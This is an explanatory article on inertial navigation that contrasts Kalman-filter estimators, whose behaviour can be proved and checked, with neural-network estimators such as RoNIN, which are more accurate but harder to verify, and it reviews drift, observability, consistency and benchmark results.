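# What learned inertial navigation gains in accuracy and loses in verifiability

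## What is inertial navigation, and what makes an estimator principled or learned?

Inertial navigation works out an object's position and orientation from its own accelerometers and gyroscopes. It needs no satellites, beacons or cameras. The sensors come in an inertial measurement unit (IMU), which typically holds three of each at right angles to one another. A computer starts from a known position, velocity and orientation and adds up the motion the sensors measure.

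The older users of inertial navigation include aircraft, ships, submarines, missiles and spacecraft (Woodman, 2007, *An introduction to inertial navigation*). Small silicon sensors have since put an IMU in every smartphone, and *RoNIN* (Yan, Herath and Furukawa, 2019) adds virtual-reality headsets, drones, autonomous cars and humanoid robots to the list. Many of these also carry a camera or a satellite receiver, but the IMU keeps working indoors and in tunnels, where satellite signals fail, and in a dark room or a pocket, where a camera is no use.

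For most of the field's history, engineers have built physics-based estimators, which they derive from the equations of motion and a model of the sensor noise. Since the late 2010s, researchers have also trained neural networks to infer movement directly from IMU readings. On cheap sensors the networks are often far more accurate, but they lack the error analysis that comes with a physics-based estimator. Whoever decides whether a drone may rely on a network therefore needs another reason to trust it. Anyone who wants to deploy an opaque AI system based on its test results has the same problem, although navigation errors can at least be measured in metres.

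### From sensor readings to a position

A gyroscope measures the rate of rotation. An accelerometer measures specific force, which is acceleration minus gravity. A phone's accelerometer reads about 9.8 m/s² upward when the phone is lying still on a table and zero when it is in free fall. To recover the acceleration, the computer has to add gravity back, so it needs to know which way is down relative to the sensor. The position estimate therefore depends on the orientation estimate, and *Using Inertial Sensors for Position and Orientation Estimation* (Kok, Hol and Schön, 2017) treats the two as a single linked problem.

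Some systems keep the sensors level on a motorised platform. Nearly all current ones are strapdown systems: the sensors sit rigidly on the vehicle and turn with it, and software does the levelling. Liu, Caruso and colleagues (2020), in *TLIO*, a tracking system for headsets, use update equations that amount to this:

$$R_{k+1} = R_k \, \exp\big((\omega_k - b_g)\,\Delta t\big)$$

$$v_{k+1} = v_k + \big(R_k (a_k - b_a) + g\big)\,\Delta t$$

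$$p_{k+1} = p_k + v_k\,\Delta t + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(R_k (a_k - b_a) + g\big)\,\Delta t^2$$

Here $v$ is velocity, $p$ is position, and $R$ is the orientation, written as a matrix that rotates sensor axes into world axes. The gyroscope reading is $\omega$ and the accelerometer reading is $a$. Each sensor has a bias, a slowly changing offset in its readings, and $b_g$ and $b_a$ are the current estimates of these biases. Gravity is $g$, pointing down, and $\Delta t$ is the time between readings, which is 5 milliseconds for a 200 Hz sensor.

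The first line rotates the orientation by the small angle the sensor has turned since the last reading; $\exp$ converts that angle into a rotation matrix. The second line rotates the accelerometer reading into world axes, adds gravity so that a phone at rest has zero acceleration, and updates the velocity. The third line updates the position. The results become the starting values for the next reading. These equations ignore the Earth's rotation, which has a negligible effect for a pedestrian. Kok and colleagues estimate the resulting Coriolis acceleration at about 0.0002 m/s² for someone walking at 5 km/h, far below the error of a phone's accelerometer.

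### Why the errors grow

Nothing in this loop removes errors. If the accelerometer has an uncorrected constant bias $b$, then after time $t$ the velocity is wrong by $bt$ and the position by $bt^2/2$. A bias of 0.01 m/s², about a thousandth of gravity, gives a position error of 18 m after 60 seconds.

A gyroscope bias of $b$ radians per second tilts the estimated orientation by $bt$ after $t$ seconds. The computer then adds gravity back in a slightly wrong direction, which leaves a false horizontal acceleration of about $gbt$. Integrating once gives a velocity error of $gbt^2/2$, and integrating again gives a position error of $gbt^3/6$. For a bias of 0.01 degrees per second, the position error is about 62 m after 60 seconds. With these two example biases, the gyroscope becomes a larger source of error than the accelerometer after about 18 seconds. After five minutes, the accelerometer has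 contributed 450 m of error and the gyroscope 7.7 km.

Even a constant tilt error causes a large position error. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2018) calculate in *IONet* that an orientation error of one degree produces a position error of 8.56 m within 10 seconds.

Measurements on real devices give similar results. Woodman ran the strapdown equations on 500 one-minute recordings from a stationary silicon IMU. The average drift was 152.67 m, with only 1.76 m of it vertical, as expected if a small tilt caused part of gravity to be counted as horizontal acceleration. Kok and colleagues left a Sony phone on a table and found several metres of drift after 10 seconds. Calibrating the sensor beforehand helps, but the biases change over time. Over a 55-minute recording, the phone's gyroscope biases shifted by 0.008 to 0.017 degrees per second, depending on the axis, so even a perfect calibration at the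 start would have left errors of about the size in the worked example by the end.

The two drift formulas hold for roughly ten minutes, according to *Inertial Sensor Performance Revisited* (Blum, 2023). After that, the curvature of the Earth matters because a position error changes the direction that the computer takes for vertical. This feeds back on the tilt, and the horizontal error begins to oscillate with a period of 84.4 minutes, the Schuler period. An accelerometer bias then produces a bounded oscillation, while a gyroscope bias produces steady growth with an oscillation on top. These effects matter for airliners and submarines, but a phone's position estimate becomes too inaccurate to use long before they appear.

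How fast a system drifts depends largely on its price. The prices and uses below come from a primer by the sensor maker VectorNav. The biases are representative values that VectorNav used to calculate the drift of a stationary unit. One "mg" is a thousandth of the acceleration due to gravity.

| Grade | Price | Typical use | Accelerometer bias | Gyroscope bias | Drift after 60 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
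| Consumer | under $10 | smartphones | 10 mg | 100°/hour | 400 m |
| Industrial | $100–1,000 | drones | 1 mg | 10°/hour | 40 m |
| Tactical | $5,000–50,000 | guided munitions | 0.1 mg | 1°/hour | 5 m |
| Navigation | over $100,000 | military | 0.01 mg | 0.01°/hour | 0.5 m |

The drift figures are optimistic because they assume no initial velocity error and a gyroscope bias already known about as well as the sensor's stability allows. In these figures, the best sensors drift 800 times less than the cheapest, partly because they detect rotation differently. A laser gyroscope detects the shift that rotation causes between two light beams travelling in opposite directions around a closed path. A phone's gyroscope detects the sideways push that rotation gives a tiny vibrating piece of silicon.

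### Prediction, correction and covariance

Navigation systems usually correct drift with information from outside the loop, such as a satellite position fix or, on an underwater vehicle, a velocity reading from sonar. The information can also be a fact about the motion. For example, a foot flat on the ground has zero velocity, so a computer that detects footfalls from a sensor on a shoe can reset the velocity error at every step.

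The Kalman filter is the standard tool for combining such information with IMU measurements. It alternates between prediction and correction. Navigation systems mostly use the extended Kalman filter, which replaces the nonlinear equations of rotation with linear approximations around the current estimate.

In the prediction step the filter runs the strapdown equations forward and enlarges its stated uncertainty. That uncertainty is the covariance, a matrix $P$. Its diagonal entries are the expected squared errors in position, velocity, orientation and so on, and its other entries record how those errors go together. USAFA ECE's *Block 2 — Inertial Error Growth and State Propagation*, a US Air Force course reading, gives the rule as

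$$P_{k+1} = F_k P_k F_k^{\top} + Q_k$$

where $F$ describes how an error at one moment carries over into the next, and $Q$ adds the fresh uncertainty from sensor noise and whatever else the motion model leaves out.

In the correction step, the filter moves its predicted estimate part of the way towards a new measurement, giving more weight to whichever of the two is less uncertain. Kok and colleagues illustrate the weighting with two sensors that measure an object's position along a line. One measures 0, with an error variance of 0.25, and the other measures 2, with a variance of 1. The plain average is 1, but the weighted estimate is 0.4, and its variance of 0.2 is smaller than that of either sensor.

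The off-diagonal entries of the covariance $P$ let the filter correct quantities other than the one measured. Because a tilt error pushes the position off in a predictable direction, the filter can use a position fix to correct the tilt as well. *Inertial Navigation Meets Deep Learning* (Cohen and Klein, 2023) shows the resulting error as a sawtooth that climbs between fixes and drops at each one. These corrections depend on a realistic covariance, because if $P$ is too small, the filter gives too little weight to the measurement that would correct its error.

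### Regression on a window of readings

A phone in a pocket often gets no position fixes at all. Neural networks offer another way to limit drift. Cohen and Klein trace one of their first uses in inertial navigation to 2003, when one was used to estimate a land vehicle's position from several sensors. Chen and colleagues applied deep networks to IMU data alone. They divided the data into windows of 200 readings, or two seconds, and trained a network to output the distance travelled and change of heading in each window. Joining these outputs gives the path. The training data came from one person walking with a phone in a motion-capture room, which recorded the true position to within a centimetre. Training adjusted the network's weights to reduce the squared difference between its output and the true values. This is a form of regression, which means fitting a function that maps inputs to numbers.

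Errors still add up from window to window, but the method avoids integrating raw acceleration twice. This is surprising because the readings in a window do not determine the displacement. The derivation in *IONet* shows that displacement also depends on the velocity at the start of the window, and an IMU at rest gives the same readings as one moving at constant velocity. The network therefore has to rely on a motion prior, meaning what it has learned about how people typically move. Walking produces a roughly sinusoidal acceleration whose frequency rises with speed, and strides lengthen as people walk faster, so the shape of the signal carries a good deal of information about velocity, but only while the person is walking.

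Yan and colleagues regress a horizontal velocity from a one-second window. Liu and colleagues regress a three-dimensional displacement and its covariance, and pass both to an extended Kalman filter as though they came from another sensor. Their estimator is a hybrid because a physical model makes the prediction and a network supplies the measurement.

### Two ways to score an estimator

The common measure of accuracy is the absolute trajectory error (ATE), the root-mean-square distance between the estimated path and the true one:

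$$\text{ATE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert p_i - \hat p_i \rVert^2}$$

Position error is in metres and easy to read, but it tends to grow with path length, so figures from different test sets are hard to compare. It also leaves out the covariance.

The normalized estimation error squared (NEES) tests whether the covariance is right. For an error vector $e$ and a reported covariance $P$ it is

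$$\text{NEES} = e^{\top} P^{-1} e$$

In one dimension, an error of 3 m scores 9 if the reported standard deviation is 1 m, and 1 if it is 3 m. If the covariance is correct, the average score over many trials equals the number of quantities in $e$, which is 3 for a position in space. An average of 30 would mean squared errors are about ten times as large as stated, and 0.3 would mean the reported uncertainty is far too large. Engineers call an estimator consistent when its errors agree with its covariance. The average can hide inconsistency, since understated uncertainty on one stretch of a path may cancel overstated uncertainty on another.

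An estimator can have a small ATE and a poor NEES. For a drone that must keep clear of a wall, a 2 m error with a stated uncertainty of 20 cm may be worse than a 5 m error with a realistic one.

### What "principled", "learned" and "verifiable" mean

An estimator is principled if its designers derived it from a stated model whose assumptions someone can check, and learned if they fitted it to data. A principled estimator can still perform badly, as Woodman's position error of 150 m in a minute shows. Principled estimators also contain fitted numbers, such as the noise figures in $Q$, which come from recording a stationary IMU for about six hours. But these figures describe properties of the sensor that another laboratory can measure again, whereas a single weight in a neural network describes no such property.

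Step counters fall between principled and learned estimators. The one Yan and colleagues used for comparison moves the position forward 0.67 m for each step it detects. This fixed step length is a crude assumption, but it is explicit, so we can tell without an experiment that it will fail for a small child.

"Verifiable" is a slipperier word, because it covers at least four things that an estimator can have separately.

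One form of verification is proof in advance. The drift formulas are a modest example. Blum turns longer versions of them into charts that show a designer, before any hardware exists, how good the sensors must be for a given position error. Kalman filters have stronger theorems. In both cases the proof is about the model, and it applies to the device only as far as the model's assumptions hold there.

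Testing means running the estimator on data where the true motion is known and measuring the error. It works equally well on equations and networks, and it can reveal errors that a proof left out. When Blum compared his predictions with simulated flights, the predictions did well for constant biases and noise, but errors that appear only when the aircraft manoeuvres could add significantly to the total. A test covers only some conditions, so one on office workers carrying phones is poor evidence of how the estimator will perform for firefighters crawling through smoke.

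Monitoring happens during operation, when the true position is unknown. A filter can compare each new measurement with its prediction and raise an alarm when the gap is much larger than the covariance allows. This check works only if the covariance is trustworthy and the measurement does not share the fault. It also depends on the motion. Blum calls in-flight calibration possible but not guaranteed, because some sensor errors become observable only on certain trajectories.

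Finally, an investigator may want to explain a failure. Woodman did this with his drifting IMU. Since the unit had not moved, he could replace the accelerometer readings with their true values and run the calculation again. The drift hardly changed, so the gyroscopes were the main cause. He could isolate them because each term in the strapdown equations stands for a physical quantity whose error he could remove separately. An investigator can alter a neural network's inputs and watch the output change, but the network's weights don't correspond to a similar list of possible causes.

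## What can be proved about a physics-based filter, and on what assumptions?

The strongest proofs in inertial navigation concern the Kalman filter, and they apply in full only to linear systems. A turning vehicle is not a linear system, so engineers have spent decades working out how much of the theory still holds under rotation, changing biases and imprecisely known sensor noise.

### The recursion, with numbers

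Suppose that the true state $x$ changes linearly and that a sensor measures a linear function of it:

$$x_{k+1} = F x_k + u_k + w_k, \qquad y_k = H x_k + n_k$$

Here $u_k$ is the motion that the inertial sensors report, $w_k$ is the error in that motion, with covariance $Q$, and $n_k$ is the measurement noise, with covariance $N$. The prediction step is

$$\hat x^-_{k+1} = F \hat x_k + u_k, \qquad P^-_{k+1} = F P_k F^{\top} + Q$$

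where the minus sign marks a value from before the measurement. The correction step has a standard form, which Hager and Bryne (2026), in *Closed-loop vs. Open-loop Kalman Filter Architectures in Airborne Aided Inertial Navigation*, also use:

$$K_k = P^-_k H^{\top}\big(H P^-_k H^{\top} + N\big)^{-1}$$

$$\hat x_k = \hat x^-_k + K_k\,(y_k - H \hat x^-_k), \qquad P_k = (I - K_k H)\,P^-_k$$

The gain $K$ sets how far the estimate moves towards the measurement.

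In a simple example, a trolley moves along a straight rail, so $F = H = 1$. Its estimated position starts at 0 m, with a variance of 5 m². At each step the inertial sensors measure 10 m of travel, which adds 1 m² of variance, and then a position fix arrives with a variance of 2 m².

In the first step, the filter predicts a position of 10 m with a variance of 6 m². The gain is 6/(6 + 2) = 0.75. If the fix is 14 m, the new estimate is 10 + 0.75 × 4 = 13 m, and its variance is 0.25 × 6 = 1.5 m². In the second step, the prediction is 23 m with a variance of 2.5 m², and the gain is 2.5/4.5 = 0.56. A fix of 21.2 m brings the estimate to 22 m and the variance to 1.11 m². After more steps, the variance settles at 1 m² and the gain at 0.5. If the starting variance is 100 m² instead, the variance falls to 1.19 m² after two steps and settles at the same limit.

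The readings of 14 m and 21.2 m did not affect the variances; readings of 0 m and 500 m would also have given 1.5 and 1.11 m². In the linear case, the covariance depends only on $F$, $H$, $Q$, $N$ and its own starting value, so a designer can calculate it for a whole mission before anyone builds the vehicle and find out, for instance, how often the vehicle will need a fix. But a reading of 500 m should cast doubt on the model, and the reported variance would still be 1.11 m². Detecting such a reading requires a separate test of the difference between measurement and prediction.

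### Optimality and stability

The optimality theorem assumes that the model is linear and that the noise has zero mean, is uncorrelated over time, and has exactly the covariances $Q$ and $N$. It also assumes that the initial estimate and its covariance are correct. Under these assumptions, no other linear estimator has a smaller mean squared error, and $P$ is the true covariance of the error, so the average NEES equals its reference value. If the noise and the initial error are also Gaussian, no estimator, linear or nonlinear, has a smaller mean squared error with the same model and measurements.

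Given the last qualification, a neural network that beats a Kalman filter on pedestrian data doesn't contradict the theorem, because the network has a motion prior that the filter's model lacks.

An optimal estimate can still be a bad one, and its error can grow forever. A second theorem gives conditions under which the effect of a wrong start dies away. J. J. Deyst and C. F. Price proved it in 1968, and Barrau and Bonnabel (2014), in *The Invariant Extended Kalman filter as a stable observer*, restate it. In discrete time, its two main conditions are that for some window of $M$ steps and some positive constants $\alpha_1, \alpha_2, \beta_1, \beta_2$, at every time $n$,

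$$\alpha_1 I \preceq \sum_{i=n-M}^{n-1} \Phi_{n,i+1}\, Q_i\, \Phi_{n,i+1}^{\top} \preceq \alpha_2 I$$

$$\beta_1 I \preceq \sum_{i=n-M}^{n} \Phi_{i,n}^{\top} H_i^{\top} N_i^{-1} H_i\, \Phi_{i,n} \preceq \beta_2 I$$

The matrix $\Phi_{j,i}$ converts an error at time $i$ into the corresponding error at time $j$, and $\preceq$ means that the inequality holds in every direction of the state. The first condition, uniform controllability, requires fresh noise to reach every part of the state within each window. The second, uniform observability, requires the measurements within each window to carry at least a minimum amount of information about every part of the state. If both hold, along with some milder bounds on the matrices, $P$ stays between two fixed positive limits. Without noise, $e^{\top}P^{-1}e$, the expression that defines NEES, then shrinks exponentially from any starting error.

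Stability requires process noise. If the trolley's designer sets $Q$ to zero, the variance keeps falling, and after 100 fixes the gain is about 0.01. If the wheels then slip by a metre, the next fix corrects only about a centimetre of the error.

### What the measurements cannot reveal

Observability is the condition that an IMU fails on its own. *Tutorial on Aided Inertial Navigation Systems* (Berkane, 2026) tests it by following a small initial error $\xi_0$ forward in time and checking whether the error would ever affect the sensor's measurements. The error is unobservable if $H A^k \xi_0 = 0$ for every step $k$, where $A$ moves the error forward by one step and $H$ maps the error to its effect on the measurement.

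For a sensor that measures the vehicle's velocity along its own axes, such as wheel odometry or Doppler sonar, this becomes

$$k\,\Delta t\;(g \times \xi_\theta) + \xi_v = 0 \quad \text{for every } k$$

where $\xi_\theta$ is the orientation error and $\xi_v$ the velocity error. At $k = 0$ the equation forces $\xi_v$ to be zero. The rest, $g \times \xi_\theta = 0$, rules out any tilt, since the sensor would register the resulting velocity error. A rotation about the vertical passes the test, and position does not appear in the equation at all. So the three coordinates of position and the heading are unobservable. Two people who walk the same route from different front doors, one facing north and the other east, produce the same readings. Perfect velocities from a neural network, if they were also relative to the body, would leave the same four unknowns.

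Other sensors remove some of these ambiguities. In Berkane's analysis, satellite position fixes determine everything if the vehicle accelerates in a suitable direction, but they leave the heading unobservable at constant velocity. Adding a compass makes the heading observable even at rest, provided the magnetic field is not vertical. Sightings of three known landmarks that are not on one line are also enough.

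An IMU alone offers no correction of this kind. A designer can assume that the accelerometer mostly measures gravity, which helps with tilt, but position and heading remain unobservable, so the lower limit $\beta_1$ does not exist and $P$ grows without bound. For a phone in a pocket, the theory therefore correctly predicts a large drift, like Woodman's 150 m in a minute.

A nonlinear filter can understate its own uncertainty. According to *An Observability-Constrained Magnetic-Field-Aided Inertial Navigation System* (2024), the position and heading uncertainty of an odometry-aided system can never fall below its initial value, as long as the initial errors are uncorrelated. An extended Kalman filter can violate this limit because it recomputes its linear approximations at each new estimate. Slight mismatches between these approximations can make the heading look observable, so the covariance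 shrinks even though the filter has gained no information. The paper constrains the approximations to preserve the true unobservable directions. In simulation and on real data, this made the estimates more accurate and the reported uncertainty more consistent with the actual errors.

Observability also depends on how the designer models the sensor, even when the hardware is the same. *Learned IMU Bias Prediction for Invariant Visual Inertial Odometry* (Altawaitan, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof that in camera-aided navigation the IMU bias is observable if the designer models it as noise and unobservable if the designer models it as an unknown input.

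### Small errors, for the extended filter

Because the extended Kalman filter linearizes around its current estimate, its covariance depends on the measurements, so a designer cannot calculate it exactly in advance. A large error also produces a wrong gain, which can enlarge the error. Barrau and Bonnabel describe this as a positive feedback loop that may end in divergence, in which the error grows instead of settling.

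The best-known guarantee comes from *Stochastic stability of the discrete-time extended Kalman filter* (Reif, Günther and colleagues, 1999), which proves that the error stays bounded if the system satisfies a nonlinear version of the observability condition and the initial error and the noise are small enough. Karvonen and Särkkä (2016), in *Fourier–Hermite Series for Stochastic Stability Analysis of Non-Linear Kalman Filters*, object that engineers can rarely verify these assumptions and in practice can assess stability only after running the filter. They offer a method for checking stability beforehand and demonstrate it on a system with one variable. A typical inertial filter has fifteen variables, three each for position, velocity, orientation, accelerometer bias and gyroscope bias.

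The bound is also very conservative. *Inverse Extended Kalman Filter* (2022) notes that the guarantee no longer holds if the error exceeds the bound at any instant, but that in practice the filter remained stable for much larger errors. Exceeding the bound therefore doesn't prove that the filter will fail, but an engineer who has seen a filter work far beyond the bound has only test results to rely on there, much like someone who has tested a neural network.

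Later work covers a wider range of systems but does not remove this difficulty. *Stochastic stability of the extended kalman filter with intermittent observations* covers measurements that arrive irregularly, as satellite fixes do in a city, but again requires small noise and a small initial error. Karvonen, Bonnabel and colleagues (2018) analyse a broad class of nonlinear filters under strong assumptions, including linear measurements. *Convergence of the extended Kalman filter with small and state-dependent noise* (2025) shows that the effect of a wrong initial estimate fades exponentially, given small noise and several technical conditions.

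### A better definition of error

Some of the trouble comes from defining the error as the difference between the true and estimated states. In Barrau and Bonnabel's example, a car drives at speed $u$ with heading $\theta$, and its estimated heading is $\hat\theta$. The error in its first position coordinate grows at the rate $(\cos\hat\theta - \cos\theta)\,u$. This rate depends on both headings, so the same ten-degree mistake has a different effect when the car drives north than when it drives east. If we instead measure the position error along the car's own axes, a ten-degree mistake moves the estimate sideways at the same rate whichever way the car is going.

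The invariant extended Kalman filter applies this idea to the full navigation problem. It puts orientation, velocity and position into one matrix and replaces subtraction with a kind of division:

$$\chi = \begin{pmatrix} R & v & p \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \eta = \hat\chi\,\chi^{-1}$$

A perfect estimate makes $\eta$ the identity matrix. Barrau and Bonnabel proved that $\eta$ evolves independently of the path exactly when the equations of motion $\dot\chi = f(\chi)$ satisfy

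$$f(ab) = f(a)\,b + a\,f(b) - a\,f(I)\,b$$

for all matrices $a$ and $b$ of this form. Systems with this property are called group-affine, and the inertial equations without biases are among them. Writing $\eta = \exp(\xi)$ then gives an equation for the error vector $\xi$ (orientation, velocity, position) that is exactly linear, even for large errors:

$$\dot\xi = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ g_\times & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & I & 0 \end{pmatrix}\xi$$

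Here $g_\times$ is the matrix that takes the cross product with gravity. The equation describes how drift builds up in the strapdown equations, with tilt error leading to velocity error and then position error, but it does not depend on the vehicle's path. In Berkane's numerical comparison, the equation matched the true error to within rounding. A conventional first-order approximation was off by 7.02 m after five seconds on a straight path and by 6.57 m on a circular one.

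Barrau and Bonnabel used this equation to extend the 1968 theorem to navigation. If the linear conditions hold along the true path, the invariant filter converges from any initial error within some fixed radius, which stays the same for the whole journey. Older proofs placed conditions on the estimated path, which nobody can predict. An engineer can often check the conditions on the true path in advance. With three known landmarks that are not on one line, for example, the theorem covers every bounded trajectory. The result is still local, and it assumes noise-free sensors.

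A filter for a cheap IMU must also estimate the sensor's biases, but adding them to the state destroys the group-affine property. In the error equation in *Pedestrian Dead Reckoning using Invariant Extended Kalman Filter* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2025), the gravity terms are unchanged, but the new columns for the biases contain the estimated orientation, velocity and position, so the error again depends on the estimate. Zhang and colleagues, who strapped an IMU costing about a dollar to a foot, estimate the biases anyway because it reduces drift, and call this "only an engineering treatment". Altawaitan and colleagues keep the biases out of the filter by having a neural network predict them, which restores the symmetry but makes the filter depend on a learned component.

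Even without biases, sensor noise enters the invariant error through the estimated state, so a designer cannot calculate the covariance for a mission quite as in the linear case. Berkane presents equivariant filters as a newer answer to the bias problem. They use a broader kind of symmetry and linearize around a fixed point instead of the moving estimate, but in general they do not recover the exactly linear error equation.

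The symmetry improves accuracy most when the filter starts with a large error or goes a long time without good measurements. In 50 simulations of a vehicle with satellite fixes, Berkane found that the invariant filter had smaller orientation and velocity errors than a conventional one during the first seconds. The difference in position error was more modest.

### Tuning and calibration

Every theorem so far takes the noise covariances as given. In practice, engineers adjust them by hand, often upwards, because a larger $Q$ keeps the gain high and makes the filter more stable. Karvonen and Särkkä mention the usual drawback, a loss of accuracy. A simulation by Barrau and Bonnabel shows that it also reduces verifiability.

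In one simulation, a vehicle drove round a 10-metre circle and sighted three landmarks every second. The initial errors had standard deviations of 15 degrees and 1 m, and the sensors had no noise. With a very small $Q$, plausible for high-precision inertial sensors, the conventional filter diverged and the invariant one converged. Multiplying $Q$ by 10,000 stopped the conventional filter from diverging, though it still converged more slowly than the invariant one. But $Q$ is supposed to describe the sensors, so once an engineer has changed it that much to keep the filter stable, the covariance calculated from it no longer indicates how accurate the filter is.

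Calibration errors can do more damage. Ćaran, Milić and colleagues (2026), in *Observability Analysis and Online Calibration of Visual-Inertial-Wheel Odometry for 4WIS4WID Mobile Robots*, simulated a robot with four independently steered and driven wheels. Its extended Kalman filter combined an IMU, a camera and wheel encoders. In half of the settings, the filter started with wrong parameters: wheel radii off by 1%, wheel positions by 1 cm, steering angles by about 0.6 degrees, the relative position of the IMU by 10 cm, its orientation by about 0.6 degrees and its clock by 10 ms. The filter either corrected these parameters as the robot drove or held them fixed. They ran each setting 20 times. The NEES covers both position and orientation, so it should average 6 for a consistent filter.

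| Starting parameters | Online calibration | Mean NEES | Relative position error, longer segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | on | 3.56 | 0.0055 m |
| Correct | off | 10.39 | 0.0111 m |
| Wrong | on | 3.72 | 0.0060 m |
| Wrong | off | 170.75 | 47.4 m |

For a consistent filter, the average of 20 independent scores at any one moment would fall between about 4.6 and 7.6 in 95% of cases. With calibration on, the filter's uncertainty estimates were therefore somewhat too large, which Ćaran and colleagues attribute to a noise floor they had added. They attribute the 10.39 to parameter errors missing from the covariance, but this is hard to reconcile with the parameters having started out correct in that setting.

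In the last row, five of the 20 runs diverged, yet the median NEES was only 2.03, so the errors in a typical run were smaller than its covariance indicated. An engineer who had tried the robot two or three times could easily have missed the problem. The runs diverged even though the filter has a check that discards wheel measurements too far from their predictions. The engineer could have inspected every equation in the filter, but the equations described a robot with slightly different wheels.

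Online calibration fixed this, but it has its own observability conditions. Ćaran and colleagues proved that a robot that never turns cannot determine its wheel positions, and that one that keeps its steering angles constant cannot determine two of the four parameters of each wheel, however long it drives. Straight lines and circles, the obvious choices for a calibration run, therefore leave some parameters undetermined.

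### Why airliners leave the inertial solution uncorrected

Since a filter can diverge even when its designers understand it well, safety-critical aviation limits what a diverging filter can affect. Most research systems use a closed loop. The filter estimates the error in the inertial position, velocity and orientation, subtracts it from the inertial solution and resets its error estimate to zero. Airliners typically use an open loop. The inertial computation runs on separate hardware and never receives a correction. The filter estimates how far that solution has drifted, and the system combines the two to produce its output. If someone jams or fakes the satellite signal, or if the filter diverges, the aircraft still has an inertial position that the fault has not touched. (Bounding the error of the combined output is a separate task, for which aviation uses protection levels.)

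Hager and Bryne measured how much this separation degrades performance. They gave both architectures the same fifteen-state filter, sensor models and position fixes with 1 m of noise, and simulated eleven flights of 5 to 95 minutes. They ran each configuration 50 times with random noise, at three grades of IMU.

With good sensors or short flights, the open loop was more accurate because noise in the position fixes could not enter the inertial computation. Heading, which the fixes determine only weakly, benefited most. Feeding corrections back into a navigation-grade system made its biases wander slightly and its covariance inconsistent.

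An open loop becomes less reliable as drift accumulates, because the filter's linear equations are valid only for small errors and the error they describe keeps growing. With a tactical-grade IMU, the open loop performed worse than the closed loop on flights longer than about 30 minutes. With a consumer-grade one, it began to diverge within a few minutes on most flights. Hager and Bryne also ran trials with an accelerometer bias of 0.5 m/s² that was not given to the filter, far more than a calibrated high-end sensor would have. The open loop diverged early, while the closed loop estimated the bias and recovered. Occasional resets can keep an open loop stable over long flights, but each reset passes the filter's estimate into the inertial solution.

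An airliner can use this protection because its navigation-grade IMU drifts slowly enough to be useful by itself. A small drone's uncorrected inertial solution becomes useless within minutes, so its designer has to feed the corrections back, along with any errors in them.

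## How much more accurate are learned estimators, and where does the accuracy come from?

Neural networks have reduced errors most on phones, which lack an airliner's sensors and regular position fixes. On one large set of recordings, the RoNIN network had an average error of 5 m for people outside its training data, compared with 458 m for double integration. But double integration is a weak baseline, and the networks' advantage is much smaller, and sometimes disappears, when they are compared with methods that also use knowledge of how people or robots move.

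### From IONet to RoNIN

IONet's outputs for each window, a distance $\Delta l$ and a change of heading $\Delta\psi$, extend the path as follows:

$$\psi_n = \psi_{n-1} + \Delta\psi_n, \qquad x_n = x_{n-1} + \Delta l_n \cos\psi_n, \qquad y_n = y_{n-1} + \Delta l_n \sin\psi_n$$

Chen and colleagues trained a separate network on about two hours of data for each way of carrying the phone. They tested the networks on two-minute walks by four people, three of whom had provided no training data. The error stayed within about 2 m 90% of the time, 30 to 40% less than a step counter's. The method's weak point is heading, because one wrong heading change rotates the rest of the path.

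RoNIN takes its heading from the phone's own orientation estimate instead. This estimate also rotates the readings into axes of which one is vertical. The network then receives one second of data (200 readings of six numbers each) and outputs a horizontal velocity $\hat v$. In training, its target is the true displacement over that second. In use, it makes a new prediction every five readings, and the path is the running sum

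$$\hat p_{k+1} = \hat p_k + \hat v_k\,\Delta t, \qquad \Delta t = 0.025 \text{ s}$$

A learned estimator that predicts velocity needs only one integration to get position, instead of the two needed when starting from acceleration. A constant velocity error of 0.05 m/s therefore adds 3 m of position error every minute.

Yan and colleagues also collected 42.7 hours of far more varied data from 100 people in three buildings, with three models of Android phone. Each person wore one phone in a harness, where its camera could track the true path to within 0.3 m over ten minutes. They carried a second phone as they liked, in a hand, bag or pocket, and its IMU supplied the network's input. Fifteen of the 100 people appeared only in the test data.

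The table shows the ATE in metres for people outside the training data, on these recordings and on two older datasets. RIDI is the name of both a dataset and an earlier learned method. The last three rows are versions of RoNIN with different network architectures.

| Estimator | RIDI data | OXIOD data | RoNIN data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double integration | 32.01 | 1941.41 | 458.06 |
| Step counting | 1.94 | 3.26 | 27.67 |
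| RIDI | 1.71 | 4.50 | 15.66 |
| IONet | 12.50 | 2.63 | 32.03 |
| RoNIN, ResNet | 1.67 | 6.71 | 5.14 |
| RoNIN, LSTM | 2.08 | 7.12 | 5.32 |
| RoNIN, TCN | 1.66 | 7.76 | 5.70 |

The ResNet's error is less than a fifth of the step counter's on RoNIN's own data and 14% lower on the RIDI data, but twice as high on the OXIOD data. The step counter assumes that the phone stays in a fixed position on the body and that its owner walks forwards. People in the RoNIN recordings handled their phones freely, which breaks both assumptions.

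Yan and colleagues attribute the OXIOD result to poor orientation estimates. This can't be the whole explanation, because their step counter used the same estimates. However, they had trained the networks for that dataset with accurate orientations from a motion-capture system and used the poor estimates only in testing. The step counter required no training, so this mismatch didn't affect it.

Two of the competing methods, RIDI and IONet, were also at a disadvantage on the RoNIN data. RIDI could not handle such a large dataset, so Yan and colleagues trained it on a tenth of the data. They had to write their own version of IONet because its code was not public. They also trained a single IONet network for all ways of carrying the phone, which Chen and colleagues had found less accurate than training a separate network for each.

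### Later networks and their baselines

Newer networks have improved on RoNIN, but by much less than RoNIN improved on step counting. *X-IONet* (Shen and Chen, 2025) uses attention, which lets a network weigh different parts of its input against one another, both across time and across the six sensor channels. It passes the result to a Kalman filter. On the official RoNIN test recordings, it reduced the error from 4.11 m to 3.10 m (25%) for people in the training set and from 5.26 m to 4.79 m (9%) for new people. The reduction for new people is 7% when measured from the 5.14 m that Yan and colleagues originally reported.

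*FDIO* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) splits the signal into a slow part, which mostly reflects the movement of the torso, and a fast part, which includes the swinging of the arm that holds the phone, and processes each in a different part of the network. Its error on RoNIN data was 4.48 m, compared with 6.13 m for a retrained RoNIN ResNet. Averaged over five datasets, the errors were 3.22 m for FDIO and 4.83 m for the ResNet.

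These papers report different scores for RoNIN itself. *Trust to Teach* (2026) reports two more, one from each of two IMUs, with everything else the same.

| RoNIN network as run by | Test on RoNIN data | ATE |
|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues | new people | 5.14 m |
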